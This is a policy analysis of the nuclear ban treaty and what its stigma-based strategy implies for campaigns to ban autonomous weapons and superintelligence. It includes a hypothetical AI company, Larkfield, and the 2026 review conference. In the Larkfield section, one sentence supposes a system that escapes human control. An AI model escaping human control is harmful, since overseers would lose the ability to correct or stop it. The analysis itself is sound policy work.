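# Lessons of the nuclear ban treaty for campaigns to prohibit AI that its main developers will not give up

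## The nuclear ban treaty and the two AI bans compared with it

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (TPNW) is the first multilateral treaty to ban nuclear weapons completely. A conference in New York adopted it on 7 July 2017 with 122 votes in favour, and it entered into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in writing it, and none has joined since. Its supporters went ahead without them because they hoped a legal ban would stigmatise the weapons and eventually change the conduct of the states that keep them.

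Two campaigns seek to ban forms of artificial intelligence despite resistance from leading military powers or AI companies. One wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The other wants a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost all cognitive tasks. In this report, a holder is any state or company that has, builds or is trying to build what a ban would prohibit. The nuclear ban treaty is the most ambitious attempt so far to outlaw something without its holders' agreement.

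### What the treaty forbids

A state that joins the nuclear ban treaty promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, to transfer or receive them, or to use or threaten to use them. The treaty also restricts states that own no warheads, because a member may not let another country station nuclear weapons on its territory or assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids. The ban on stationing is relevant to the European countries that host American weapons and to Belarus, which hosts Russian ones.

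Members must enforce the ban against people and on territory under their jurisdiction, with criminal penalties if necessary. They must also care for people under their jurisdiction who were harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and take steps to clean up contaminated land.

Nuclear-armed states can join the treaty in two ways. A state can dismantle its arsenal first, then join and let an international authority verify the result. Or it can join while still armed, take its weapons off operational status at once, and destroy them under a binding timetable of up to ten years. But according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*, the treaty has no verification regime of its own, and members keep up their existing inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The political scientists Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without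 the Nuclear-Weapon States*, explain that the negotiators lacked the expertise to design inspections for nuclear arsenals, so they wrote down a procedure for working them out later with the states that have the arsenals.

### From Oslo to the General Assembly

The ban grew out of disappointment with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The NPT recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), commits its other members to do without nuclear weapons, and obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. NPT conferences in 1995 and 2000 agreed on lists of disarmament steps. In 2005 the Bush administration, supported by Russia and France, refused to honour them, arguing that another government had made the promises. Müller and Wunderlich treat this as the end of step-by-step disarmament within the NPT. Each step is meant to prepare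 the next, so the process cannot work if a change of government cancels the earlier steps.

Right after the 2005 conference, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a disarmament group, began looking for another route and took the 1997 landmine ban as its model. Like-minded governments and campaigners had negotiated that ban outside the usual forums, with a deadline and without vetoes, despite opposition from great powers. In 2007 the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, formed around the same idea.

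This approach is called humanitarian disarmament. It bans weapons because of the harm they do to people, without waiting for the states that hold them to agree. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* dates the concept to the landmine campaign's 1997 Nobel Peace Prize and lists the partnership between campaigners and small and medium-sized states as one of its features.

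For nuclear weapons, the approach meant talking less about deterrence and more about what a detonation does to people. Three governments hosted conferences on the subject. The chairs' summaries are in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). In Oslo, in March 2013, delegations from 127 states heard experts on blast, radiation and emergency response. The Norwegian chair kept to findings of fact, chiefly that no state or international body could adequately handle the immediate emergency after a detonation. In Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, with 146 states present, the chair went much further. He observed that states had in the past eliminated weapons after outlawing them, and he called for a diplomatic process, with a specific timeframe, to produce a legally binding instrument.

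The third conference, in Vienna in December 2014, drew 158 states. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists four nuclear-armed states among them, the United States, Britain, India and Pakistan, and adds that China sent observers. Austria closed the meeting with a pledge in its own name to work with others to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons. The order of the verbs matches the strategy behind the ban, which was to stigmatise the weapons first, then prohibit them, and then eliminate them. The American delegation told the conference that it had come to listen and that it supported neither a ban nor a fixed timetable for elimination. It defended the incremental approach by citing an 85 percent cut in the United States' stockpile since 1967.

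States could be concerned about the effects of nuclear weapons without supporting a ban, though campaigners sometimes counted their concern as support. At the NPT review conference in April 2015, Austria spoke for a very large group of states in saying that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons again under any circumstances. Two days later Australia spoke for 26 states, most of them American allies, and argued that nuclear weapons could be eliminated only by engaging the states that have them. Australia ended its argument with the words "There are no short cuts." Japan, Finland, Georgia and Iceland joined both statements.

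After that conference failed to agree on a final document, supporters of a ban gave up on forums where the nuclear powers could block them and moved to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The move also shaped the text, because a full disarmament convention, with technical provisions for dismantling arsenals, would have needed the knowledge of the nuclear-armed states. Ban supporters settled for a short prohibition they could write themselves.

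In August 2016 a working group in Geneva recommended negotiations by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the group, and NTI notes that every vote against came from an American ally. That October the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the talks by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions (Reif 2016, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*). The full Assembly confirmed the decision on 23 December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions; the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted no (Common Dreams 2016). Negotiators met for one week in March 2017 and a little over three weeks in June and July.

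UNODA's *Treaty overview* records the final vote as 122 in favour, one against and one abstention. Wikipedia's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* says that the Netherlands voted against, Singapore abstained and 69 states did not vote. The result looks more lopsided than governments' opinions were, because most opponents did not take part.

Fewer states have joined the treaty than voted for it in 2017. In October 2020 it reached the fifty ratifications it needed to enter into force. When its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, it had 75 states parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Signatories have announced that they intend to join but have not yet taken on the treaty's full obligations. Even counting them, the total is 101 states, so at least 21 of the governments that voted for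 the text have neither signed nor joined. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the absentees that matter most for disarmament: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, as well as the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection. The conference closed on 4 December with a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

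### What supporters claimed for it

A treaty binds only the states that join it. With every nuclear-armed state outside, the ban could not remove any warheads by itself, and the states that negotiated it did not design it to. In the preamble, they described a legal prohibition as "an important contribution towards" a world free of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had given them a similarly modest mandate, which was to negotiate an instrument to prohibit the weapons, "leading towards their total elimination."

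States had already banned biological and chemical weapons, so before the treaty nuclear weapons were the only weapons of mass destruction without a comprehensive ban. ICAN's leaflet *A ban on nuclear weapons* argues that once a weapon is illegal, people increasingly see it as illegitimate, and it loses political status and then the money for its production. ICAN also argues that each new member strengthens the norm and adds to the pressure on the nuclear-armed states. It concedes that none of those states has joined, but replies that governments change.

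It supports that answer with the precedent of France and China, which opposed the NPT when other states negotiated it and joined decades later. But the NPT admitted them as recognised nuclear powers and they gave up no weapons by joining, which weakens the precedent. ICAN's examples of disarmament are more relevant. South Africa dismantled its entire arsenal in the early 1990s, and Kazakhstan gave up more than 1,400 weapons that the Soviet Union had left on its territory. Both did so a quarter of a century before the ban existed, so their examples are evidence that a state can decide to live without nuclear weapons, but not that a treaty written by others can lead it to that decision.

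### The two campaigns about AI

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in 2013. It has sought a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and wants it in place before such weapons spread. Many governments and campaigners use the International Committee of the Red Cross's description as a reference point. Under that description, a weapon is autonomous if it performs two "critical functions" itself, selecting a target and attacking it. A drone whose pilot decides when to fire therefore falls outside the definition, even if software does all the flying. The campaign wants the law to require meaningful human control, that is, enough human judgement over each attack, but it does not oppose military AI in general.

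Within six months of the campaign's launch, governments agreed to discuss the subject in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva treaty forum that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One of those protocols banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. The first talks took place in May 2014. The CCW decides by consensus, as did the forums that supporters of the nuclear ban had left, so a single determined government can block a protocol. By the third round of talks, in 2016, Human Rights Watch was already complaining that the forum's habit was to "go slow and aim low".

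The campaign against superintelligence is much younger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technology, published a short *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, were among the first to sign. The organisers wrote that many leading AI companies have superintelligence as a stated goal, and Meta had indeed named a division after it a few months before. The statement was a public appeal, with no draft treaty or diplomatic forum. At that stage the campaign resembled ICAN in 2007 more than the 2017 treaty conference.

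### Three kinds of refusal

The phrase "the holders will not join" covers quite different situations, and a method that works in one may fail in another.

Nuclear-armed states refuse to give up weapons they already have. Their military doctrines are based on these weapons, and joining the treaty would start a timetable for destroying them. These states also have allies that own no nuclear weapons but rely on someone else's. The allies cast the votes against the working group's report in 2016, and one of them cast the only vote against the treaty itself. Müller and Wunderlich trace the dispute to two incompatible ideas of security. One side believes that the threat of nuclear retaliation keeps it safe, while the other sees that threat as the danger. A ban has to overcome the belief in deterrence as well as the cost of dismantling the weapons.

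States racing to build a weapon are refusing to give up something they do not yet have. When the campaign against autonomous weapons began, most governments held that fully autonomous weapons did not exist, and the United States said as late as November 2015 that there was broad agreement on this. A state without the weapon has little or nothing to destroy, which ought to make a ban easier to accept. But it also does not know what it would be giving up, and it fears that a rival will get there first. Human Rights Watch uses this fear to argue for a ban, because one country's acquisition could push others to follow, but a defence ministry can take it as a reason to hurry. A state can also resist a ban without openly defending the weapon. American policy at the time, which "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of such weapons, committed the government to nothing. A state that stays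 out of one ban may still support another. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and has not joined the nuclear ban treaty, was the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

Private companies cannot sign treaties, and international law reaches them mainly through the governments that regulate them. The nuclear ban treaty, for example, obliges each member to suppress forbidden activity by anyone under its jurisdiction. If the United States joined a ban on superintelligence and enforced it, an American AI company would have to comply even if it objected. But the ban would not legally restrict the company's research at home if the United States stayed out, even if a hundred other countries signed. Companies also depend on customers, investors and employees who may care about their reputation, and some accept limits that no law requires. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian manufacturer,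 pledged early in the campaign against autonomous weapons not to build armed robots that take humans out of the decision. It is much less certain that a company with far more at stake would do the same, and a ban on superintelligence may meet reluctance from both companies and governments that want their own companies to win.

The nuclear ban treaty is direct evidence only about states that already hold a weapon, while the AI campaigns have to deal with governments in an arms race and with companies. Can a ban change what the main holders of a technology do even if they reject it? If so, does the same mechanism work on these governments and companies?

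## What stigma is and how a treaty is supposed to create it

The nuclear ban treaty is meant to influence states outside it through stigma, a disgrace that lowers the standing of those who have or do the stigmatized thing. The ancient Greeks used the word for signs cut or burnt into the body of a slave, a criminal or a traitor, but it now usually means the disgrace itself.

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman defined stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but added that whether an attribute discredits someone depends on what people expect of that person. A middle-class boy can go to the public library without worrying about who sees him, but Goffman quotes a professional criminal who looked over his shoulder before going into one, in case anyone who knew him was watching. The meaning of nuclear weapons also depends on who has them. They help to mark North Korea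 as an outlaw, while France regards its own as proof that it is a great power.

### The parts of a stigma

Researchers after Goffman used the word loosely, and the sociologists Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, tried to pin it down. They apply it only where four things happen together:

- Labelling: people pick out one difference among many and give it a name.
- Stereotyping: they connect the name with bad characteristics.
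- Separation: they treat those who carry the label as "them", a different kind of people from "us".
- Status loss: those who carry the label fall in rank and meet discrimination, for instance over jobs or housing.

A label has little effect unless people associate it with a stereotype. In a 1987 experiment that Link and Phelan describe, Link and other researchers gave people descriptions of a person, randomly labeling half of them as being about a former mental patient and the rest as being about a former back-pain patient. They also asked whether mental patients in general are dangerous. People who thought so tended to reject the former mental patient, but the belief had no effect on how they responded to the back-pain patient. A treaty can supply a label such as "illegal weapon", but whether the label stigmatizes the weapon depends on what its audience already believes about the weapon,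 or can come to believe.

Link and Phelan add the condition that the people doing the stigmatising must have power. Psychiatric patients may call certain doctors "pill pushers", think of them as cold and arrogant, avoid them and joke about them. The patients are then labelling, stereotyping and separating, and even discriminating in a small way. But the doctors keep their salaries and their authority, so they do not become a stigmatised group. This condition is a problem for a treaty written by states without nuclear weapons and aimed at the world's strongest military powers.

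### Taboo, illegality and unpopularity

Stigma is easy to confuse with taboo, which is a prohibition so widely internalised that people hardly consider breaking it. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that using nuclear weapons became "practically unthinkable", although Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, had predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. The American leaders who came to regard their use as unthinkable still kept their arsenal and saw no disgrace in having it. There is therefore a taboo on using nuclear weapons without much stigma on possessing them, and the long record of non-use is poor evidence that the states that have them are ashamed of it.

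Something can also be illegal without carrying enough disgrace to stop anyone. The Kellogg-Briand Pact outlawed war in 1928. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Bombs, Bans, and Norms* (2016) that the pact had lost its force within three years, when Japan invaded Manchuria. Austria, by contrast, was stigmatized in 2000 without having broken any law. After the far-right Freedom Party entered the government following a free election, fourteen European Union governments cut back diplomatic contacts, and President Chirac of France avoided standing next to the Austrian chancellor in a group photograph. The European Commission held that it would cut working relations only if Austria breached the EU treaties.

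Unpopularity is the weakest of the three. Many people openly dislike lawyers, politicians and Wall Street investors. Link and Phelan use these groups to show that if the concept of stigma left out power, it would cover anyone whom somebody resents. A poll showing opposition to a weapon or a company measures unpopularity, which may or may not lead to lost contracts, allies or staff.

### The weapon or its holder

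Campaigners usually speak of stigmatising the weapon they oppose. An article on the international relations website E-IR describes how states banned chemical weapons, landmines and other arms by framing them as evil in themselves, whoever uses them. Some defenders of nuclear weapons also like this framing, because it spares the governments that own them from stigma.

*The Potential Stigmatizing Effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, by the political scientists Sauer and Reveraert (2018), argues that stigmatising nuclear weapons but not the states that have them makes no sense for anyone who wants disarmament. The stigma is meant to change what those states do, and weapons cannot feel shame. Pretorius (2017), a supporter of the ban, defines stigmatising as branding something "(or someone)" disgraceful, which allows for stigmatising both the weapons and the states. In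 an earlier article, which Sauer and Reveraert quote, Pretorius wanted the public to see nuclear-armed states as Gollum, the odious creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

It matters whether a campaign condemns the weapon or its holder, because a government can agree that a weapon is terrible and go on owning it. In 2010 the five recognised nuclear powers joined the other members of the NPT in expressing "deep concern" about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of nuclear war. Sauer and Reveraert report that ban supporters read this as a sign of shared values. But a believer in deterrence can share that concern, because deterrence is supposed to prevent nuclear war. Condemning the holder makes this kind of agreement harder and also gives the holder more reason to fight back.

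Some nuclear-armed states already carry a stigma. The NPT has helped to make outcasts of states that broke its rules or stayed outside them, such as North Korea. Sauer and Reveraert point out that this stigma served non-proliferation, and that the same treaty left the five recognised nuclear powers in an exclusive club, whose members also hold the vetoes in the UN Security Council. The ban treaty makes no exception for these five. Its supporters want French warheads to carry much the same stigma as North Korean ones.

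### How a treaty is supposed to do it

John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research gave the fullest account of the method in 2014, three years before the treaty, and Bukhari (2025) summarises it in the *Journal of Contemporary Studies*. Borrie describes framing, the deliberate effort to give people a shared understanding that moves them to act together. Campaigners begin by linking nuclear weapons to arms that states have already banned, such as landmines and cluster munitions. They stress a value that nearly everyone accepts, the protection of civilians in war, and extend it to nuclear weapons. If this succeeds, the participants come to see nuclear weapons differently.

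Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's executive director, argued in 2017 that stigma should matter even to a state that refuses to join the treaty, because it creates a sense of unacceptability that can be "incompatible with the identity a state wishes to hold in the world" (quoted in Sauer and Reveraert). By this reasoning, a government that sees itself as law-abiding and humane would find its arsenal increasingly hard to justify. Fihn spoke for the campaign, and the governments negotiating the treaty had a wider mix of motives.

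Sauer and Reveraert describe two routes from this discomfort to a change of policy. Leaders may come to accept the norm themselves, or citizens, parliaments and the press may accept it first and put pressure on the leaders, which is more likely in a democracy. The second route has had a limited effect in the Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear weapons. A Dutch peace organisation collected 40,000 signatures, enough to force a parliamentary debate in April 2016. The debate lasted more than four hours and produced several motions in favour of a ban. The Dutch government then abstained when its NATO allies voted against opening negotiations, and it was the only NATO government to attend them. Public pressure led it to take part but did not change its view of deterrence, and it cast the only vote against the finished treaty.

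Banks and pension funds are another channel, because they depend on their reputations. The Norwegian state pension fund had excluded Lockheed Martin, Safran and other companies over their nuclear weapons work before the treaty existed. In 2018 KBC, the largest Belgian bank, dropped all companies connected with nuclear weapons and cited the treaty as a reason. Losing an investor is a small but real cost to a company, of the kind that Link and Phelan's definition requires. These exclusions don't show how much that loss matters to the government that buys the missiles.

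This account still has to meet the condition about power. To argue that it does, Sauer and Reveraert use the philosopher Hannah Arendt's distinction between strength and power. Strength belongs to a single person or object, as muscle or firepower does. Power is the ability to act in concert, so it belongs only to a group and lasts while the group holds together. On this view, a nuclear arsenal gives a state strength. The states without one had always been the majority, but they had never organised themselves, and in Arendt's phrase they were the "latent ally of the minority". When 122 of them wrote a treaty over the objections of the nuclear powers, they used power in Arendt's sense. Müller and Wunderlich likewise call the treaty an act of self-empowerment by the have-nots.

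This explains how the majority could make law, but Link and Phelan also ask whether the stigmatisers can get the wider culture to accept their view, and whether they control access to things the stigmatised want. For a person these are schools, jobs and housing, while for a state they might be trade, alliances or a seat at important meetings. The members of the ban treaty control few of the things states want, and they have not shut any nuclear-armed state out of anything it values much. Sauer and Reveraert concede that a majority's disapproval is not a stigma while the nuclear-armed states still regard their weapons as prestigious.

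### Five ways to respond

Sauer and Reveraert list five responses to an attempt at stigma, and only one of them leads to disarmament.

A holder can avoid the subject. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and the European countries that host American bombs do not discuss them. Sauer and Reveraert also count the boycott of the treaty negotiations as avoidance. Bukhari goes further and treats the boycott as proof that the stigma is working. That is too generous, because governments also stay away from talks they consider pointless, and Israel's silence is decades older than the ban. If giving in and refusing both count as success, no response could count against the theory. Better evidence would be a change in conduct that a holder's security interests do not explain.

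Rejection means that the holder accepts that some conduct is disgraceful but denies being guilty of it. For example, on the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France issued a statement saying, "We do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it." They added that their legal obligations would not change. Critics of the treaty fear that rejection will strengthen holders' attachment to the weapons.

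Counter-stigmatisation means turning the stigma into a source of pride. Nuclear-armed states say that their weapons serve a higher purpose by ensuring the nation's survival and maintaining international order. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, also appealed to national pride when he wrote in 2015 that giving up Britain's Trident missiles would visibly reduce the country's authority and turn it into "a kind of military capon".

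A state practises evasion when it admits the awkward fact but blames someone else for it. India blames China and Pakistan, Pakistan blames India, and North Korea blames the United States. The excuse is hard to answer because it may be sincere and even correct, and shaming India does nothing about China's missiles.

The remaining response is acceptance, in which the holder agrees with the judgement and changes in order to rejoin the group. Sauer and Reveraert's best nuclear example is South Africa. According to Archbishop Desmond Tutu, President de Klerk called giving up the bomb an essential part of the country's move from "pariah state" to accepted member of the family of nations. The example is imperfect because South Africa was a pariah because of apartheid and had never publicly admitted to having the bomb. It shows that a government can improve its standing by giving up an arsenal, but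 not that the arsenal had damaged its standing in the first place.

Sauer and Reveraert thought Britain was the nuclear-armed state most likely to give way in the medium term, because Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of its main opposition party, was a lifelong supporter of nuclear disarmament. Eight years later, Britain has still not joined the treaty.

### When the holder has other values

*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) gives the fullest account of what decides between these responses, by comparing three countries. West Germany after the Second World War came to share the Allies' judgement of Nazism, dealt with its past in public and regained its place. Austria in 2000 shared Europe's democratic values but denied having betrayed them. The fourteen governments that had imposed sanctions on it lifted them after seven months with the Freedom Party still in office,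 and Austrians celebrated. Cuba did not share the values behind the American embargo and made defiance of Washington part of its identity. By 2009 the United States was the isolated party, with the UN General Assembly condemning the embargo by 187 votes to 3.

Adler-Nissen concludes that shaming is unlikely to make a state comply unless the state accepts the moral authority of those who shame it. Material resources matter too. A poor country recovering from war may have little choice but to conform, while a very powerful one may feel free to ignore the shaming. Goffman had observed the same thing in individuals. Most people with a stigma share everyone else's beliefs about what is normal, which is why the stigma hurts. But some are "insulated" by beliefs of their own and are not troubled by it.

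Three cases chosen to illustrate three types cannot test the theory, and West Germany had also lost a war and been occupied. Research on human rights is consistent with the theory, though. Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, says in UChicago News' *When does shaming work* that shaming often provokes resistance and makes abuses worse. The description of her book in Big Brains' *Why shaming other countries often backfires* adds that governments use shaming most where it is least likely to help.

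Nuclear-armed states fall somewhere between Austria and Cuba. Most of them say they respect the laws of war, so they share part of the campaigners' moral vocabulary, but they mostly deny that a policy of deterrence violates those laws. Fihn's argument works only if they see a contradiction between the two. Considine argues that making possession illegitimate would take a stronger challenge to the existing nuclear order than the treaty's supporters have been willing to mount.

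### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for banning something without its holders comes to this:

1. The banned thing can be identified.
2. A large majority of states condemns it in law.
3. Its holders care about that judgement.
4. The cost in standing can outweigh the value of keeping the thing.
5. This happens before the harm is done.

If all five premises are true, a ban can change how holders behave even if they refuse to join it. This argument from stigma is no stronger than its weakest premise. If each premise had an independent four-in-five chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. In practice the premises are not independent, since a holder who cares more about its reputation also loses more when that reputation is damaged.

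Identification comes first because people must be able to tell who has the forbidden thing. Otherwise, holders can deny having it and bystanders cannot know whom to blame. Nuclear warheads are fairly easy to identify, although Israel has shown that a state can have them without officially acknowledging it.

It is unclear how large a majority of states the treaty needs. The Strategist's *Nuclear norms and the UN ban treaty* suggests that the treaty's influence on norms will begin to strengthen once it has more than a hundred parties, and will grow further if some American allies defect. It had 75 parties in November 2026, about two-fifths of the world's states. The French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, whom Bukhari cites, argues that the norm will stay stuck at the first stage of the standard model, in which a norm emerges, then spreads rapidly, and finally becomes something that states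 take for granted. Krepon objects to judging the norm by the number of parties at all. He thinks at least some nuclear-armed states must accept a norm against the weapons before the rest become exceptions. If all nine stay out, each can point to eight other respected states that have done the same.

The argument needs one premise that a government cares about the judgement and another that it changes its behaviour as a result. A government may dislike criticism, spend money on answering it and still keep every warhead. It will give up the weapon only if the standing it loses by keeping the weapon, plus what it would save by giving it up, outweighs the weapon's value to the government. Campaigners can increase the loss of standing or persuade the government that the weapon was never worth much.

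Timing is the premise that supporters discuss least. Krepon notes that seven decades passed between the 1925 protocol against using chemical weapons and the convention against having them. Even an established stigma may not last. In *Keeping banned weapons banned*, an episode of the podcast Air Power and International Security, Patricia Shamai of the University of Portsmouth credits stigma with limiting the use of chemical and biological weapons and warns that it is now eroding. Nobody knows the deadline for nuclear disarmament. A state that disarms after eighty years has still done so in time if no nuclear war has happened first.

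### One AI developer, five premises

Suppose an AI company called Larkfield says openly that it wants to build superintelligence and expects to do so in five years. Suppose 110 states have joined a treaty that prohibits developing superintelligence, but Larkfield's home government has not. Only stigma is then left to restrain the company at home.

The campaign has to begin by saying what Larkfield is doing wrong. The company trains a larger model every year and sells each one to hospitals, banks and software firms, so no single model is obviously the forbidden one. Larkfield could delete the word "superintelligence" from its website, call its programme "advanced assistance" and change nothing else. This would be avoidance in Sauer and Reveraert's sense, and it is easier for Larkfield than for a state with missile silos. The treaty would need a test that outsiders can apply, such as a limit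 on the computing power used to train a model, and that catches dangerous systems without condemning every useful one.

The example assumes that the legal majority exists. This majority matters to Larkfield mainly because of the people who live in the 110 states, including customers, investors and engineers the company would like to hire. If those states also closed their markets to Larkfield, they would have the control over access that Link and Phelan ask for, and that members of the nuclear ban treaty mostly lack. But closing a market is a sanction, which can hurt a company even if the people who run it feel no shame.

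People at Larkfield may react differently to the stigma. Its founder may think that the treaty's drafters do not understand the technology and may enjoy defying them, as Cuba enjoyed defying Washington. An engineer whose friends have begun to ask how she can work there is more likely to care, because she shares their idea of what a decent person does. The founder could respond with counter-stigmatisation, by telling staff that superintelligence will cure diseases, or with evasion, by telling them that a worse company will build it if Larkfield does not. If the engineers believe either story, most of the pressure disappears.

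In a hypothetical example, Larkfield's directors think that superintelligence would be worth $500 billion to the company and that they have a one-in-ten chance of getting there first, which makes the attempt worth $50 billion. They expect stigma to cost them $20 billion in cancelled contracts, departing staff and more expensive loans, so they carry on. To change their minds, the campaign must raise that cost above $50 billion or convince them that superintelligence would be worth less than $200 billion.

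The campaign might instead shame a rival into stopping, but that could strengthen Larkfield's incentive to race. If Larkfield's chance of winning rises to three in ten, the attempt is worth $150 billion, three times as much as before. But if the directors are racing mainly because they fear what the rival would do with superintelligence, the rival's withdrawal removes their main reason to continue. So a campaigner would need to know why a company is racing before predicting how stigma will affect it.

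Timing may be the hardest problem for Larkfield's critics. A state can dismantle nuclear weapons it has owned for decades, but if Larkfield builds a system that escapes human control, stigmatizing the company afterward will not restore that control. The stigma has to take effect within five years, while the company is still training its models. ICAN took about ten years from its founding to the opening of the treaty negotiations.

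## What the nuclear ban treaty has and has not changed

The argument from stigma assumes that nuclear-armed states care about the majority's judgement, and that the loss of standing can outweigh the value of keeping the weapons. The nuclear ban treaty is now nine years old, so there is a record to check both assumptions against.

Shame is hard to observe because a government that feels it will rarely say so, but it should have visible effects. Officials might stop praising nuclear weapons and start making excuses for them. Allies that rely on American protection might attend the treaty's meetings or even join it. Banks and pension funds might refuse to invest in the companies that build the weapons. Eventually the arsenals should shrink. A wavering ally or a lost investor would be evidence of pressure on nuclear-armed governments, but only smaller arsenals, or military plans that rely less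 on nuclear weapons, would be evidence that the pressure is enough to change their policy.

### Justifications, allies, money and warheads

Officials in nuclear-armed states sound no more embarrassed about their weapons than they did in 2017. *On Theories of Change* (Williams 2026) quotes several of them. In 2023 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called nuclear arms the only possible response to some threats to Russia. A year later Vipin Narang, an official in the Biden administration, said that the United States might have to deploy more nuclear capabilities, or different ones. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in 2025 that people now talk about tactical nuclear weapons as containable or permissible, which used to be taboo. Some of the public in allied countries has also become more accepting of nuclear weapons. In a 2024 poll, 71 percent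 of South Koreans wanted their country to build its own.

Supporters of the ban say they have at least shifted the debate from deterrence to human suffering. Müller and Wunderlich reply that the humanitarian argument was already in the preamble of the NPT, and that a group of governments got it into the final document of the NPT's 2000 conference. They credit the campaign with motivating many more people to take a stand, but note that Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, three of the governments that had done most for the humanitarian initiative, did not promptly join the treaty.

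Sweden and Switzerland have not joined the treaty, even though neither had nuclear weapons to give up and neither belonged to NATO when it opened for signature. In 2019 a Swedish inquiry advised against joining, saying that membership would rule out entering NATO later and could damage existing cooperation with the alliance. ICAN said the inquiry had misunderstood the treaty. Sweden joined NATO in 2024. The Swiss parliament told the government to join the treaty, but the government has repeatedly refused, citing the worsening security situation and its preference for working through the NPT.

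Norway, a NATO member, is a more revealing case because so little was at stake. States outside the treaty may attend its meetings as observers, who can speak and submit papers without accepting any of the treaty's prohibitions. Norway did this in 2022 and 2023, and said that attending was not a step towards joining. According to Teige (2026), in *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks*, it stayed away in 2025 and had no delegation in the room when the review conference opened in 2026. The foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told parliament that it was useful to be present where states discuss disarmament. He attributed the 2025 absence to a more dangerous situation and the importance of a united NATO. The government evidently cares what supporters of disarmament think, because it kept explaining itself to them, but it still gave up a gesture that required almost nothing of it.

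Campaigners have done better below the level of national governments, among politicians who do not control nuclear weapons. Hundreds of mayors, including those of Berlin, Rome and Washington, have signed ICAN's appeal in support of the treaty, and legislators in the United States, France and Britain have signed a separate pledge.

The evidence on finance is thin and old. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, dropped nuclear weapons and tobacco companies in 2019. ICAN, cited by Williams, estimates that banks, pension funds and other investors put $748 billion towards nuclear weapons between 2017 and 2019. That period ended before the treaty entered into force, so the figure is at best a baseline. A total of this kind also doesn't show whether any company found it harder to raise money. Arms makers are also unusually protected from nervous investors, because their main customer is a government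 that wants the product.

The arsenals are not shrinking as supporters hoped. allAfrica reported that the president of the UN General Assembly, speaking at the opening of the review conference, put the world total at more than 12,000 warheads and said it was expected to grow. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two countries without such limits for the first time since 1972.

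### The first review conference

South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presided over the review conference, which ran from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. A report prepared for the conference had recommended such a fund, financed by voluntary contributions.

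In the declaration, the members challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and described nuclear weapons as a threat to the security of every state, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. They also offered dialogue to states outside the treaty. The Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"), adds that they expressed alarm at growing military reliance on nuclear weapons, at moves to deploy new types, and at talk that makes proliferation seem normal. So the treaty's members think that nuclear-armed states have become more attached to their weapons.

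The members also urged nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, an appeal that the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) links to concern about AI. This fits poorly with a strategy of stigma, because it asks those countries to look after their arsenals more carefully. ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, had told the same conference that "there is no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability". A diplomat can reasonably want both abolition and safer weapons in the meantime, but a country that agrees to human control can present itself as responsible while keeping all its weapons.

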